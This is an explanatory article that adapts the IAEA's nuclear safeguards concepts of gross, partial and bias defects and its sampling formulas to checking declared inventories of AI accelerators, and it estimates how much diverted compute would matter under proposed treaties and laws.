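# Gross, partial and bias defects in declared inventories of AI chips

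## How nuclear inspectors define and look for a falsified item

Gross, partial and bias defects are the three sizes of discrepancy that nuclear inspectors look for when they compare a list of declared material with the material itself. The terms come from safeguards, the system the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Inspectors rarely have time to measure every item, so they must decide how many to check, and with which instrument, to have a good chance of catching a state that has taken enough plutonium or uranium for a bomb. An owner of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, could give an outside verifier the same kind of list, and the verifier would face the same decision. The IAEA, which made its first field inspection in 1962, has worked out definitions and arithmetic for this decision.

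### The list and the material

A nuclear operator's book inventory is the result of the last stocktaking, plus everything that has arrived since, minus everything that has left. Its physical inventory is the amount on hand at a given moment, which the operator measures or estimates. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), during the stocktaking or soon after it, inspectors check the operator's itemized list (the declared inventory) against the items and reconcile it with the listing that the state has sent to the agency.

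Someone who removes material from such a system can either let the books show the loss or hide it. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the book and physical inventories never agree exactly because every measurement has some error, and a diverter may hope that a small removal will be mistaken for that error. Items such as fuel assemblies can be counted, so the two totals should match, and any difference needs an explanation.

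A diverter of countable items therefore has good reason to leave the inventory list unchanged. The books still balance because the missing material is still listed, so an auditor who checks only the records would find nothing wrong. According to the IAEA, inspectors can detect this kind of diversion only by measuring the containers that lost material and comparing the results with the operator's figures. The diverter can make this harder by putting a dummy fuel assembly in place of the missing material, or by borrowing real material from another facility during the inspection.

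### Gross, partial and bias defects

The IAEA's glossary defines a defect as a statistically significant difference between the declared amount of material and the amount inspectors measure, meaning a difference larger than measurement error would plausibly produce. Inspectors set the threshold in advance so that a correctly declared item has only a small chance of crossing it. This chance, called the false alarm probability, is typically about 1%.

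The glossary sorts defects by how much is gone:

- In a gross defect, the diverter has falsified the item as far as possible, and all or most of the declared material is missing.
- In a partial defect, some fraction of the declared amount is still present.
- In a bias defect, only a small fraction of the declared amount is missing.

If an operator declares that a can holds 10 kg of material, an empty can is a gross defect, a half-full one is a partial defect, and one that holds 9.9 kg is a bias defect (if the inspector's scale is accurate enough to show the difference).

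These definitions give no percentages, and read literally they overlap, since a can with 1% missing also has "some fraction" still in it. In practice, the boundaries depend on the instruments used. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) sets numerical thresholds by tying each term to a device that inspectors use on spent fuel. This fuel comes in bundles (assemblies) of roughly a hundred to a few hundred thin rods, or pins. In the paper, a gross defect is the loss of every pin and a partial defect is the loss of 30% or more. A bias defect starts at 0.38%, or one pin in 263, so it covers the theft of a single pin from an ordinary assembly.

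The defect fraction γ is the share of an item's declared content that the diverter has taken. It is 1 for the empty can, 0.5 for the half-full one and 0.01 for the last one.

### How many items to check

Inspectors plan to detect the diversion of a significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for processing losses. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This goal amount is M in the sampling formula.

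How would a sensible diverter collect M? Every falsified item is one more chance of discovery. It follows, as the IAEA (1982) argued in a manual on safeguards statistics, that the diverter does best to falsify as few items as possible and to take as much as possible from each. Suppose that a stratum, meaning a group of items similar enough to sample together, contains N items with an average of x kilograms in each. The diverter then needs to empty at least D of them, where

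D = M/x, rounded up to a whole number.

Let β be the risk the inspector will accept of missing the diversion. The number of items to draw at random, n, is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), again rounded up.

The reasoning is short. Any one falsified item stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all D of them stay out with probability close to (1 − n/N)^D. Set that equal to the tolerable risk and solve:

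(1 − n/N)^D = β

1 − n/N = β^(1/D), hence n = N(1 − β^(1/D)).

A single falsified item in the sample counts as success. What the inspectors do next (check everything, demand better records) is a separate decision.

The IAEA's 1982 manual has an example small enough to follow by hand. A fuel plant stores 360 containers of mixed uranium and plutonium oxide powder with 0.375 kg of plutonium in each. M is 8 kg and β is 5%. Since 8/0.375 is 21.3, the diverter must empty 22 containers. The 22nd root of 0.05 is about 0.873, and 360 × 0.127 comes to just under 46. So an inspector who opens 46 containers, about one in eight, has a 95% chance of picking at least one of the empty ones. (The manual's own answer is 48, because in 1982 the IAEA left 21.3 unrounded in the exponent.)

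In practice the IAEA mostly works with three standard verification levels, low, medium and high, at which 1 − β is 20%, 50% and 90%. For the same 360 containers the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Verification level | Diverter empties 22 containers | Diverter half-empties 43 containers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 |
| 90% | 36 | 19 |
| 95% (the manual's example) | 46 | 25 |

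In the right-hand column, the diverter takes half of each container and so has to tamper with about twice as many. A smaller sample will therefore include one of them, but the inspector also has to notice that the container is half empty, which is harder than noticing that it is empty.

The 360 containers hold 135 kg in total, so a diverter cannot reach the 8 kg goal by taking less than 5.9% from each. A companion example in the manual does not account for this limit. It assumes 4% defects in the same containers and arrives at a sample of three, but taking 4% from all 360 would yield only 5.4 kg.

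The formula is approximate, but the error is harmless. Inspectors do not return checked items to the pile, so each sound item they set aside makes the falsified ones a larger share of what remains. The true risk of missing all the falsified items is therefore a little below β. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the exact calculation needs either the same number of samples or up to three fewer. For the 360 containers, it needs 45 instead of 46.

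Unequal items are a bigger problem, because the formula uses the same amount, x, for every item in a stratum. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Krieger, Burr and Norman, 2017) examines the case where contents vary and the diverter empties as few items as possible by choosing the fullest. If 16 of the 360 containers held half a kilogram each, emptying those 16 would be enough, and the inspector would need 62 checks for a 95% chance of detection, rather than the 46 calculated from the average content. This is why it helps to sort a mixed stock into strata before sampling.

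When items are sorted into strata, a diverter could take a little from each stratum and never take M from any one of them. The IAEA's manual therefore tells inspectors to sample every stratum as though all of M might be missing from it. If the diverter takes only a share of M from one stratum, the chance of failing to detect that part is β raised to the power of the share. The shares add up to one, so multiplying the chances for all the strata gives β again. In the manual's example of a uranium plant with seven strata, the overall chance of failing to detect the theft stays between 4.3% and 4.9% across three different ways of splitting it, against a target of 5%.

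The argument strictly holds only for the 1982 version of the formula, which leaves M/x unrounded. Rounding D up makes the samples slightly smaller, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly. For a pond with two classes of fuel, Krieger and colleagues found that sampling plans with a 90% detection probability in each class had only an 88.1% chance of detecting a diverter who took 2 kg from one class and 6 kg from the other. A few extra checks in each class brought the probability back to 90%.

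### Recognizing a falsified item

The IAEA distinguishes three probabilities. Selection probability is the chance that the sample contains at least one falsified item. Identification probability is the chance that the measurement reveals that a falsified item is false. Detection probability, the one that ultimately matters, is the chance that both happen. The sample-size formula gives the selection probability, which equals the detection probability only if the measurement never misses a falsified item.

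If each check recognizes a falsified item only half the time, independently of the others, a falsified container goes undiscovered with probability 1 − 0.5 × n/N. With 46 checks on the 360 containers, the chance of detection then drops from 95% to about 77%. A verification level of 90% therefore describes the size of the sample, and it gives a 90% chance of detection only if the instrument reliably recognizes the falsified items it checks.

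Inspectors use two kinds of test. An attributes test answers a yes/no question, such as whether a seal shows signs of tampering or whether a can emits radiation in the expected range. A variables test measures a quantity on a continuous scale, such as a weight or a concentration, and the inspector checks whether the result differs from the declared value by more than measurement error can explain. According to the IAEA's manual, the distinction depends on how inspectors use a reading, not on the reading's quality. A precise weighing that ends in "pass" or "fail" is a variables test used in attributes mode.

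A crude test can find a large defect because the defect only has to stand out from the test's error. The simplest test in the manual is tipping a container by hand. An inspector can feel when it holds less than half of what the label says, so tipping works down to a γ of about 0.5. As a cautious rule, the manual suggests relying on an instrument with a known error only for defects that exceed four times the relative standard deviation of its measurements. An error of 5% then reveals defects of 20% or more, and finding a 4% defect requires an error of 1%.

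The IAEA's methods fall into roughly that order, and each step takes more time per item. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), inspectors find gross defects by counting items and making simple radiation checks. To find partial defects, they weigh items or measure their neutrons and gamma rays, with an accuracy of a few per cent. To find bias defects, which build up when someone removes a little material at a time over a long period, they take samples for laboratory analysis, which is typically accurate to better than 1%.

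### One sample, several instruments

Inspectors therefore divide a sample among several methods. Detecting small defects requires a precise instrument, but a diverter who relies on them has to falsify many items, so a few precise measurements are enough. Emptying items outright requires falsifying only a handful, so inspectors need a large sample to find one, though a quick look at each item is enough.

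Krieger and colleagues modelled the inspection of a pond holding 2,500 spent fuel assemblies, each with 96 pins and 2 kg of plutonium. The fastest device is a viewer that picks up the blue glow of spent fuel under water. An experienced inspector needs about three seconds per assembly with it, but in their model it detects only assemblies with no pins left. A digital camera version takes a minute and detects losses of 30% or more. The most sensitive device is a ring-shaped gamma-ray tomograph, which detects a single missing pin. The operator has to place the assembly inside the ring, and the whole process takes seven minutes.

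To collect 8 kg, a diverter can empty 4 assemblies. Leaving one pin in each defeats the viewer and raises the number to 5. Taking 28 pins from each, just under the camera's threshold, means tampering with 14. For 90% detection whatever the diverter chooses, the plan calls for 1,094 checks:

- 379 with the tomograph, enough to hit one of the 14;
- 543 more with the camera, which makes 922 checks able to catch one of the 5;
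- 172 more with the viewer, which brings the total up to what it takes to hit one of the 4.

The measurements take about 53 hours, while measuring all 1,094 items with the tomograph would take around 128. Krieger and colleagues considered even 53 hours unrealistic for an inspection. Reaching a 90% level takes this long because four items are enough for a bomb.

Cutting back on the fine instrument, the tomograph, is worse. In another case, an inspector uses it on only 20 of 2,000 assemblies and uses the viewer on the rest. The worst-case chance of detection is about 3%, because an inspector using the viewer can never catch a diverter who leaves one pin in each assembly.

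These plans assume that the diverter takes the same amount from every falsified item, but a diverter could take different amounts. Krieger and colleagues tested a plan designed for 50% detection against one such mixture, with 4 pins taken from each of 21 assemblies and 30 pins from each of 10 others. The plan achieved 85% or 91% detection, depending on the order of sampling. They left open whether taking equal amounts is always the diverter's best choice.

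Some defects are hard to find even with more checks. Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, modelled plants that make uranium fuel. With enough attributes tests, inspectors could reach a 95% detection goal for gross defects in every form of material in the plant. They could also find partial and bias defects before workers loaded the fuel pellets into rods, though perhaps with a lower probability than the goal. After loading, sampling and measurement would probably fail because the rods would obstruct them, and inspectors would need another method, such as surveillance.

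### Accelerators, servers and H100-equivalents

The items on a list of AI hardware are accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. They work inside servers, computers that hold several accelerators (often eight) along with ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates of who controls the world's AI chips, notes that chip makers often deliver to companies that assemble servers rather than to the final owner. A chip may therefore have changed hands several times before anyone declares it. The manufacturer gives each unit a serial number, which lets a verifier match a line on the list to one physical object.

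Chip inventories also need a unit to serve the purpose that kilograms serve for plutonium, since a list may mix models of very different power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers, and the count covers dense operations, which do not gain speed by skipping zeros. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit performance instead. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e, so a thousand of them count as 2,300. In the sampling formula, x for a stratum of TPUv7s would be 2.3 and M would be an amount of computing capacity in H100e. The ratio between two chips' performance can differ between 8-bit and 16-bit operations, so a figure in H100e is hard to interpret unless its author states the precision.

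## What counts as a falsified item in a list of AI chips

The IAEA wrote its three classes of defect for nuclear material, and no published work seems to have fully applied them to AI chips. The chip versions below are therefore derived from the IAEA's definitions, with added assumptions about what an owner would declare. Much of this is easy, since an empty slot in a server is a lot like an empty can. The rest is harder because, unlike with nuclear material, an owner of chips can gain by having more than the list shows, and can misuse a chip without moving it.

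### Chip, server or rack

Defects are defined per item, so someone has to decide what counts as an item. Suppose a thief takes two chips from a server that holds eight. If the owner's list has one line per server, a quarter of that item is missing, which makes it a partial defect. If the list has one line per chip, two whole items are missing, which makes two gross defects. Nvidia also sells racks that hold 72 chips. If the list has one line per rack, taking two chips from a rack removes only 2.8% of the item, which looks like a bias defect.

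Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The IAEA calls its ring-shaped tomograph a partial defect test, although the device can detect the loss of a single fuel pin, which Krieger and colleagues class as a bias defect. If the inventory listed each pin as an item, the same loss would be a gross defect. The agency's definitions apply to either an item or a batch, which can be several items with the same specifications.

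The choice also affects D in the sampling formula, the smallest number of items that a diverter must falsify. To collect 100 chips, a diverter must falsify at least 100 items on a list of chips, 13 on a list of eight-chip servers or 2 on a list of 72-chip racks.

The most natural item is a single AI chip. Chips of one model have the same rated performance, so x in the formula is the same for each, whereas servers can hold different numbers of chips. The chip is also the unit a diverter wants, because a stolen chip can work again in another server. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips and their supply chain over hoping to find secret data centres, partly because distributed training can make many data centres act as one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think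 that owners could also declare whole clusters, but that listing individual chips makes verification easier.

Treating each die, the piece of silicon inside an accelerator, as a separate item would make the list longer without exposing any new kind of theft. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's B200, join two dies in one package, but nobody can usefully take one die and leave the other behind. The server is still useful as the batch, because once an inspector has opened it, checking all eight chips takes little more effort than checking one.

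### What the owner declares

A defect can only concern something that the owner declared. Baker and colleagues propose two kinds of declaration, one about who owns large clusters and one about how they use them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* and its companion proposals would add a registry. In that scheme, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out, each advanced chip has a unique ID, and producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. An inventory that combined these ideas might have seven entries for each chip:

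- its identity, meaning a serial number or an identifier stored in the silicon;
- its owner;
- its location, down to the server and slot;
- its model;
- its memory;
- its peak performance at a stated precision;
- its use over the period, meaning the hours it ran and the work it did.

An entry for a chip's identity, owner, location or model is either right or wrong. Memory, peak performance and hours of use are quantities, so only they can be partly missing. The error from a false model name can still be measured, though, because the model determines the chip's memory and peak performance.

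The entries an inventory needs depend on the rule being verified. Baker and colleagues point out that to verify a cap on how much compute someone may own, a verifier needs a declaration of ownership and good reason to believe that no cluster is missing from it. How the owner uses the chips is irrelevant. Under such a cap, a secret training run on a listed chip would not be a defect, because the owner has declared nothing about training. Owners will also want to keep use private more than any other entry. Baker and colleagues include model weights and training code in declarations of use, so they would have owners report these declarations only through technology that protects confidential data.

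### Three classes and one measure

The defect fraction γ puts all these falsifications on one scale:

γ = compute that the falsification removes or hides / compute declared for the item

For peak performance, both amounts are in H100-equivalents. For use, they are amounts of computing over a period, which can be counted in chip-hours if the model is right. The three classes then correspond roughly to three ways of cheating:

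| What the owner has done | Usual class | Example | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed or diverted a chip, or put a dummy in its place | Gross | An empty slot where the list shows an H100 | 1 |
| Substituted or misdeclared a model | Partial | An A100 where the list shows an H100 | 0.68 |
| Understated performance or use | Bias | An H100 that does undeclared work for 5% of the month | 0.05 |

The A100, the H100's predecessor, has a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 989 trillion for the H100, so it counts as 0.32 H100e. An owner who replaces an H100 with an A100 has therefore removed 0.68 H100e.

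The table gives only the "usual class" because the class depends on the size of the gap, however the owner produced it. If an owner replaces an H100 with an old graphics card that has 2% of its performance, γ is 0.98 and the defect is gross. Replacing the H100 with a version that runs 3% slower is also a model substitution, but it is a bias defect. Understated use can also range from a bias defect to a gross one. If an owner declares a chip idle for a month but trains a model on it throughout, γ is 1 and the defect is gross.

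Sorting by γ rather than by method matters because γ determines how many items the owner must falsify. With x as the declared compute per item, that number is

D = M/(γx), rounded up.

If M is 1,000 H100e (an illustrative figure), an owner with a large stock of H100s can reach it by removing 1,000 chips, swapping about 1,460 for A100s, or secretly using 20,000 of them 5% of the time. As with containers of plutonium, detecting removals requires the largest sample, and detecting hidden use requires the most sensitive check.

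The value of γ depends on which quantity the verifier cares about. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic throughput as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. If an owner lists an H200 but installs an H100, no H100-equivalents are missing, but 43% of the declared memory is. That could matter because memory limits the size of the model that a group of chips can hold. A verifier who cares about both quantities needs a separate γ for each.

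### More than the owner declared

In nuclear accounting, a defect normally means that less material is present than the operator declared, because plutonium has to leave the plant before anyone can make a bomb from it. An AI chip can be used where it is already installed, so its owner can cheat by declaring too little, without moving anything.

Suppose an owner lists an H100 as an A100. The listed chip accounts for 0.32 H100e, and the owner hides the other 0.68. The ratio of the hidden part to the declared part, γ, is therefore about 2.2. This ratio can exceed 1 because an owner can hide more than the list shows, even though nobody can remove more than 100% of an item.

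A diverter can sometimes falsify fewer items by disguising chips than by removing them, whereas the IAEA's sampling plans assume that emptying items requires the fewest. In a stock that the owner has listed as A100s, diverting 1,000 H100e takes about 3,170 chips if the owner removes A100s, but only about 1,460 if the owner passes H100s off as A100s. A sample just large enough to catch the removals would therefore be too small to catch the disguised H100s, even with a perfect test for them.

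Nuclear safeguards offer a partial precedent. Among the ways to conceal a diversion, the IAEA lists understating what a plant has received or produced. Until someone removes the unrecorded material, the plant holds more than its books show. Inspectors can also choose whether to test statistically for losses alone (a one-sided test) or for both losses and gains (a two-sided test). A chip verifier who tested only for losses would pass every chip that is better than declared. Testing for gains as well raises the alarm threshold only slightly, from 2.33 standard deviations to 2.58, if measurement errors follow a normal distribution and the false alarm probability stays at 1%.

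A two-sided test relies on a measurement that the owner can influence in one direction. The owner can easily slow down an H100, but it is hard to make an A100 run as fast as an H100. A speed test therefore establishes a chip's minimum capability but gives little evidence of its maximum. It catches a weak chip declared as a strong one, but a strong chip declared as weak can pass if the owner slows it down during the test. The verifier then has to identify the chip in some other way. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing it with known reference chips or, for more precision, stripping the chip layer by layer and scanning its features.

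The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose an owner has 100 H100s and 100 A100s and swaps their labels. The total in H100e is exactly right and no chip is missing, but 200 lines of the list are false. If the rules treat all compute alike, this is arguably a record-keeping error and not a violation. But if the verifier watches H100s continuously and visits A100s once a year, the owner has moved 100 H100s out of continuous monitoring. It is safer to count all 200 lines as defects and never to offset a surplus on one line against a shortfall on another.

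### A chip's time

A diverter can take a given kilogram of plutonium only once. A chip produces computation for as long as it runs, so the same chip can do declared work in the morning and undeclared work at night. The amount of computation is

C = P × u × T,

where P is peak performance, u is utilization (the share of the peak that the chip achieves) and T is time. An H100 at 40% utilization performs about 10²¹ FLOP in a 30-day month, counting 16-bit operations.

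At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP takes roughly 1,000 chips running for a month. This is the size above which the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit new training. An owner with a large stock could get there in several ways:

- remove 1,000 chips for the whole month, with γ = 1 for each;
- remove 10,000 chips for three days and put them back, with γ = 0.1 for each over the month;
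- leave 10,000 chips where they are and spend a tenth of their time on hidden work, again with γ = 0.1.

An inspector who counts the chips once, halfway through the month, will notice the 1,000 missing chips. The count will reveal the three-day removal only if it falls within those three days, and it won't reveal the hidden work. The length of the accounting period, like the choice between chips and racks, affects whether a defect is gross or partial. A three-day absence is a gross defect in each of three daily accounts, but a partial defect of one tenth in a monthly account.

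The IAEA classes a case like the hidden work as misuse rather than as a defect. Its example is an operator who puts undeclared uranium into a declared reactor, irradiates it to make plutonium and takes it out again. The reactor is intact and its declared fuel may all be there. One check is to measure the temperature and flow of the cooling water, which gives the power the reactor has produced and can reveal the extra irradiation. Applying the term "bias defect" to hidden computing therefore uses it more broadly than the IAEA does. The arithmetic of γ and D still works if M is an amount of computation over a period, but checking the stock at a single moment is no longer enough.

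The chip equivalent of the cooling-water check is what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The verifier estimates how many hours the chips were active, for example from electricity meters, and compares that with the hours the declared work should have taken. Unexplained hours may be hidden use. Some sensors might also recognize the kind of work directly. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports an experiment that recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a working GPU (a graphics processor of the kind used for AI). A detector fitted only to idling and inference (running a finished model) flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the GPU was training, including training under five kinds of disguise. The method depends on an honest reference recording, because an operator who secretly trains during that recording can teach the detector to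 accept training as normal.

Some cases are clearer when the stock of chips and their use are accounted for separately. A switched-off chip still belongs on the list, but it is not a defect if it is in its slot and the owner has declared it idle. The IAEA takes the same view of a shut-down nuclear facility, which holds nuclear material and could restart quickly. However, one accurate meter reading proves little about whether a chip will be idle next week. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime in which operators switch off hardware that nobody can verify well enough, and verifiers then check continuously that it stays off. A chip without power also cannot answer an electronic identity check, so someone may have to turn it on to tell it from a dummy.

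A chip rented to an undisclosed user is harder to classify. It's the right model in the right place, and it may have run for exactly the declared number of hours. Whether it counts as a defect depends on what the owner declared. If the owner declared only ownership and hours, there is no defect. If the owner declared that the chip spent the month serving a particular company's chatbot, but it spent the month training a model for somebody else, then γ is 1 because none of the declared work took place. A verifier who counts only active hours would miss this, because the number of hours is correct. Catching it requires checking what work the chip did.

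### Chips that are on no list

An undeclared chip makes the list incomplete, meaning that the list lacks something it should contain. It is not a defect of any kind, because defects concern correctness, which is whether the entries on the list are true, and an undeclared chip has no entry. Even a check of every entry would not find it.

After the IAEA discovered undeclared material and activities in states that had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material, it started a programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. For AI chips, the completeness gap is likely to be large at first. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, which looked only for large and visible facilities, had located the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It had identified the owners of 15.7 million, but this does not establish where those chips are.

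Naci Çankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all advanced chips, very probably keeps a record of the identifier burned into each die. If TSMC published a cryptographic fingerprint of that record (a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry), verifiers could later use the record as a trustworthy count of the chips that exist, though it wouldn't show where they went. Verifiers can also look for sites running unlisted chips by monitoring power use. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that a site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kW day and night, including cooling, or roughly as much as 20 American households. Such a site is easy to spot if it has its own meter, but if it shares one with a business that uses at least five times as much power, its use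 can be indistinguishable from the business's own, and inspectors have to visit.

Parshall's estimate of the number of visits uses the same reasoning as the sampling of nuclear containers, with businesses in place of containers. A covert training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 131 of these small sites, and the United States has roughly 235,000 places that could hide one. For a 95% chance of finding at least one site, the formula gives

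n = 235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/131)) ≈ 5,300 visits,

or about 2,650 a year over the two years that Parshall allows. If the evader picks much larger hosts for the small sites, the figure rises to about 6,700 a year. Both figures assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. Parshall also assumes that the grid data are trustworthy, which may not hold when a government is the one hiding chips, and leaves out sites that generate their own electricity.

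An owner could also split a violation, diverting some time from listed chips and running a few unlisted ones, so that neither part is large enough to trigger an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by setting each check's threshold at half the amount that matters overall.

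## How much diverted compute would matter

The M in the sampling formula still needs a value for AI chips. The IAEA was able to set its significant quantities, such as 8 kg of plutonium, because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material. Unlike critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction, these quantities include an allowance for processing losses. They are also higher for material that needs more work before it can be used in a bomb, such as uranium that is not highly enriched, for which the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235 instead of 25 kg.

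M is the significant compute quantity, an unofficial term modelled on the IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The nearest equivalent to a bomb is a training run large enough to produce a dangerous model, but nobody knows how large that is. Scaling laws predict a model's error from the compute used to train it, but they assume fixed algorithms and data, and they don't translate error into real-world abilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence until it can be done safely, wrote a draft treaty that would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that this figure is a gamble.

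The verifier therefore has to base M on a rule rather than a physical constant. It works out how many chips could secretly complete a run of the size that a law or treaty restricts.

### From a training run to a number of chips

The number of chips is the size of the run, H, divided by what one chip computes during it, which is peak performance times utilization times time:

chips = H / (P × u × T).

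Utilization does the job of the IAEA's allowance for processing losses, since no chip works at its peak rate throughout.

At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP in two years of 16-bit arithmetic, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 10²⁵ / (2.5 × 10²²) = 400 chips. The same calculation gives the rest of this table:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Why this size | H100s for a two-year run | H100s for a 90-day run |
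|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban in MIRI's draft treaty | 40 | 330 |
| 10²⁵ | Threshold in the EU AI Act | 400 | 3,300 |
| 10²⁶ | Threshold in California's SB 53 | 4,000 | 33,000 |
| 10²⁷ | Ten times the Californian threshold | 40,000 | 330,000 |

The EU and Californian laws allow runs of these sizes but impose duties such as safety evaluations and incident reports. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5. Over two years, those runs would take about 840 and 2,600 H100s, respectively.

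The time allowed for a training run matters almost as much as its size. An owner with 90 days instead of two years needs about eight times as many chips to finish the same run.

An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, and MIRI's draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation. A verifier who expects secret training to use 8-bit numbers should therefore halve every figure in the table.

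### The longest run worth starting

A single H100 could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 800 years, so M would be one chip if T had no limit. One limit on T is progress in the rest of the field, which can make a slow run obsolete before it ends.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting T years earlier gives T years of computing, but it commits the developer to the chips, methods and budget of that earlier time. If these improve at a combined rate g, the earlier ones are worth only e^(−gT) as much as those available at the end. The value of the run is then proportional to

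T × e^(−gT),

which is largest when T = 1/g. A longer run would lose to one that started later with better equipment.

Rahman applies this formula, from a 2022 model by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, with g as the sum of the growth rates of hardware, software and spending. At present, chips deliver 1.37 times as much computing per dollar each year, training methods become 3 times as efficient, and spending on the largest runs grows 3.5-fold. The longest run worth starting is then about 4.5 months. For a world under MIRI's treaty, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6%, 50% and 3%, which gives

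T = 1 / (ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03) ≈ 2 years, or 740 days.

A treaty that slows AI development makes the verifier's task harder, because an evader loses less by taking longer over a run and so needs fewer chips. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, M is about 21,000 H100s at today's pace of progress but only about 4,000 under the treaty.

The two-year figure depends on guesses about how well the treaty would work. If software improved by 20% a year instead of 50%, T would be 3.7 years and M would fall by almost half. If the treaty stopped progress altogether, as its drafters hope, the formula would set no limit. The risk of discovery would then have to set it, and that risk grows with every month in which technicians, electricians and inspectors could notice something. Rahman expects this to push evaders towards shorter runs, although a shorter run needs more hardware, which is easier to notice.

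The same growth rates determine how quickly the results of a secret run lose value, which is why Parshall aims to discover covert sites within two years. By then, the chips, methods and budgets available elsewhere have improved by a combined factor of about 2.7. This argument applies best to an evader who wants to be ahead of competitors, because a model that is dangerous in absolute terms stays dangerous after others have overtaken it.

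The timing of diversion also matters. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes that quantity in small amounts over time. Plutonium diverted in the last month is as useful as plutonium diverted in the first, but a chip diverted late has little time left to compute. An owner who removes chips at a steady rate over two years gets an average of one year of work from each, and so needs 8,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, instead of the 4,000 needed if all were removed at the start.

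### Thresholds already proposed

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets the smallest threshold, 16 H100e. Any set of chips above that size, or with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory (the total for 16 H100s), would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the 16 H100e threshold.

MIRI set the threshold at 16 H100s partly because of how long that many chips would take to train a large model. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, they take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring of training would begin, and two years to reach the banned 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual would cross the threshold by accident. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce. According to the draft, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and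 those with 10,000 are probably still fairly easy, but sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. MIRI nevertheless thinks the threshold might have to drop to 8, and admits that even 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

This threshold decides which chips must be on the list, while M concerns the chips already on it. But a verifier gains little by searching a list for ten missing chips if anyone may keep ten unlisted chips, so 16 H100e is a sensible lower limit for M.

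Parshall's figure, at the other end of the range, is roughly 20,000 H100s, which could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in 740 days at 40% utilization. This is half the 40,000 in the table because Parshall assumes 8-bit arithmetic. That assumption favours the evader, as does the assumption that the chips never stop for repairs. A single site of this size would draw about 32 MW, as much as 26,000 homes, and satellites can readily detect sites above about 10 MW. Satellites would help less if the owner diverted 20,000 chips to secret work inside a declared data centre that holds 200,000.

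*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considered rules for AI development that relies on thousands of specialized chips, because verification looked relatively tractable in that case. The two-year figures for 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP show that hundreds or a few thousand H100s may now be enough to matter.

### M and the world's stock of chips

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. If the total sold grows at that rate, it will reach about 50 million H100e around the end of 2026.

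An M of 4,000 H100e is 0.02% of the 2025 total. Broadcom alone, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 500 times M in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

A verifier could not detect such a loss by comparing world totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90% range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, omits smaller chip makers, and does not account for retired chips. A 1% error in the total would be 200,000 H100e, or fifty times M. The verifier therefore has to check individual chips against an itemized list.

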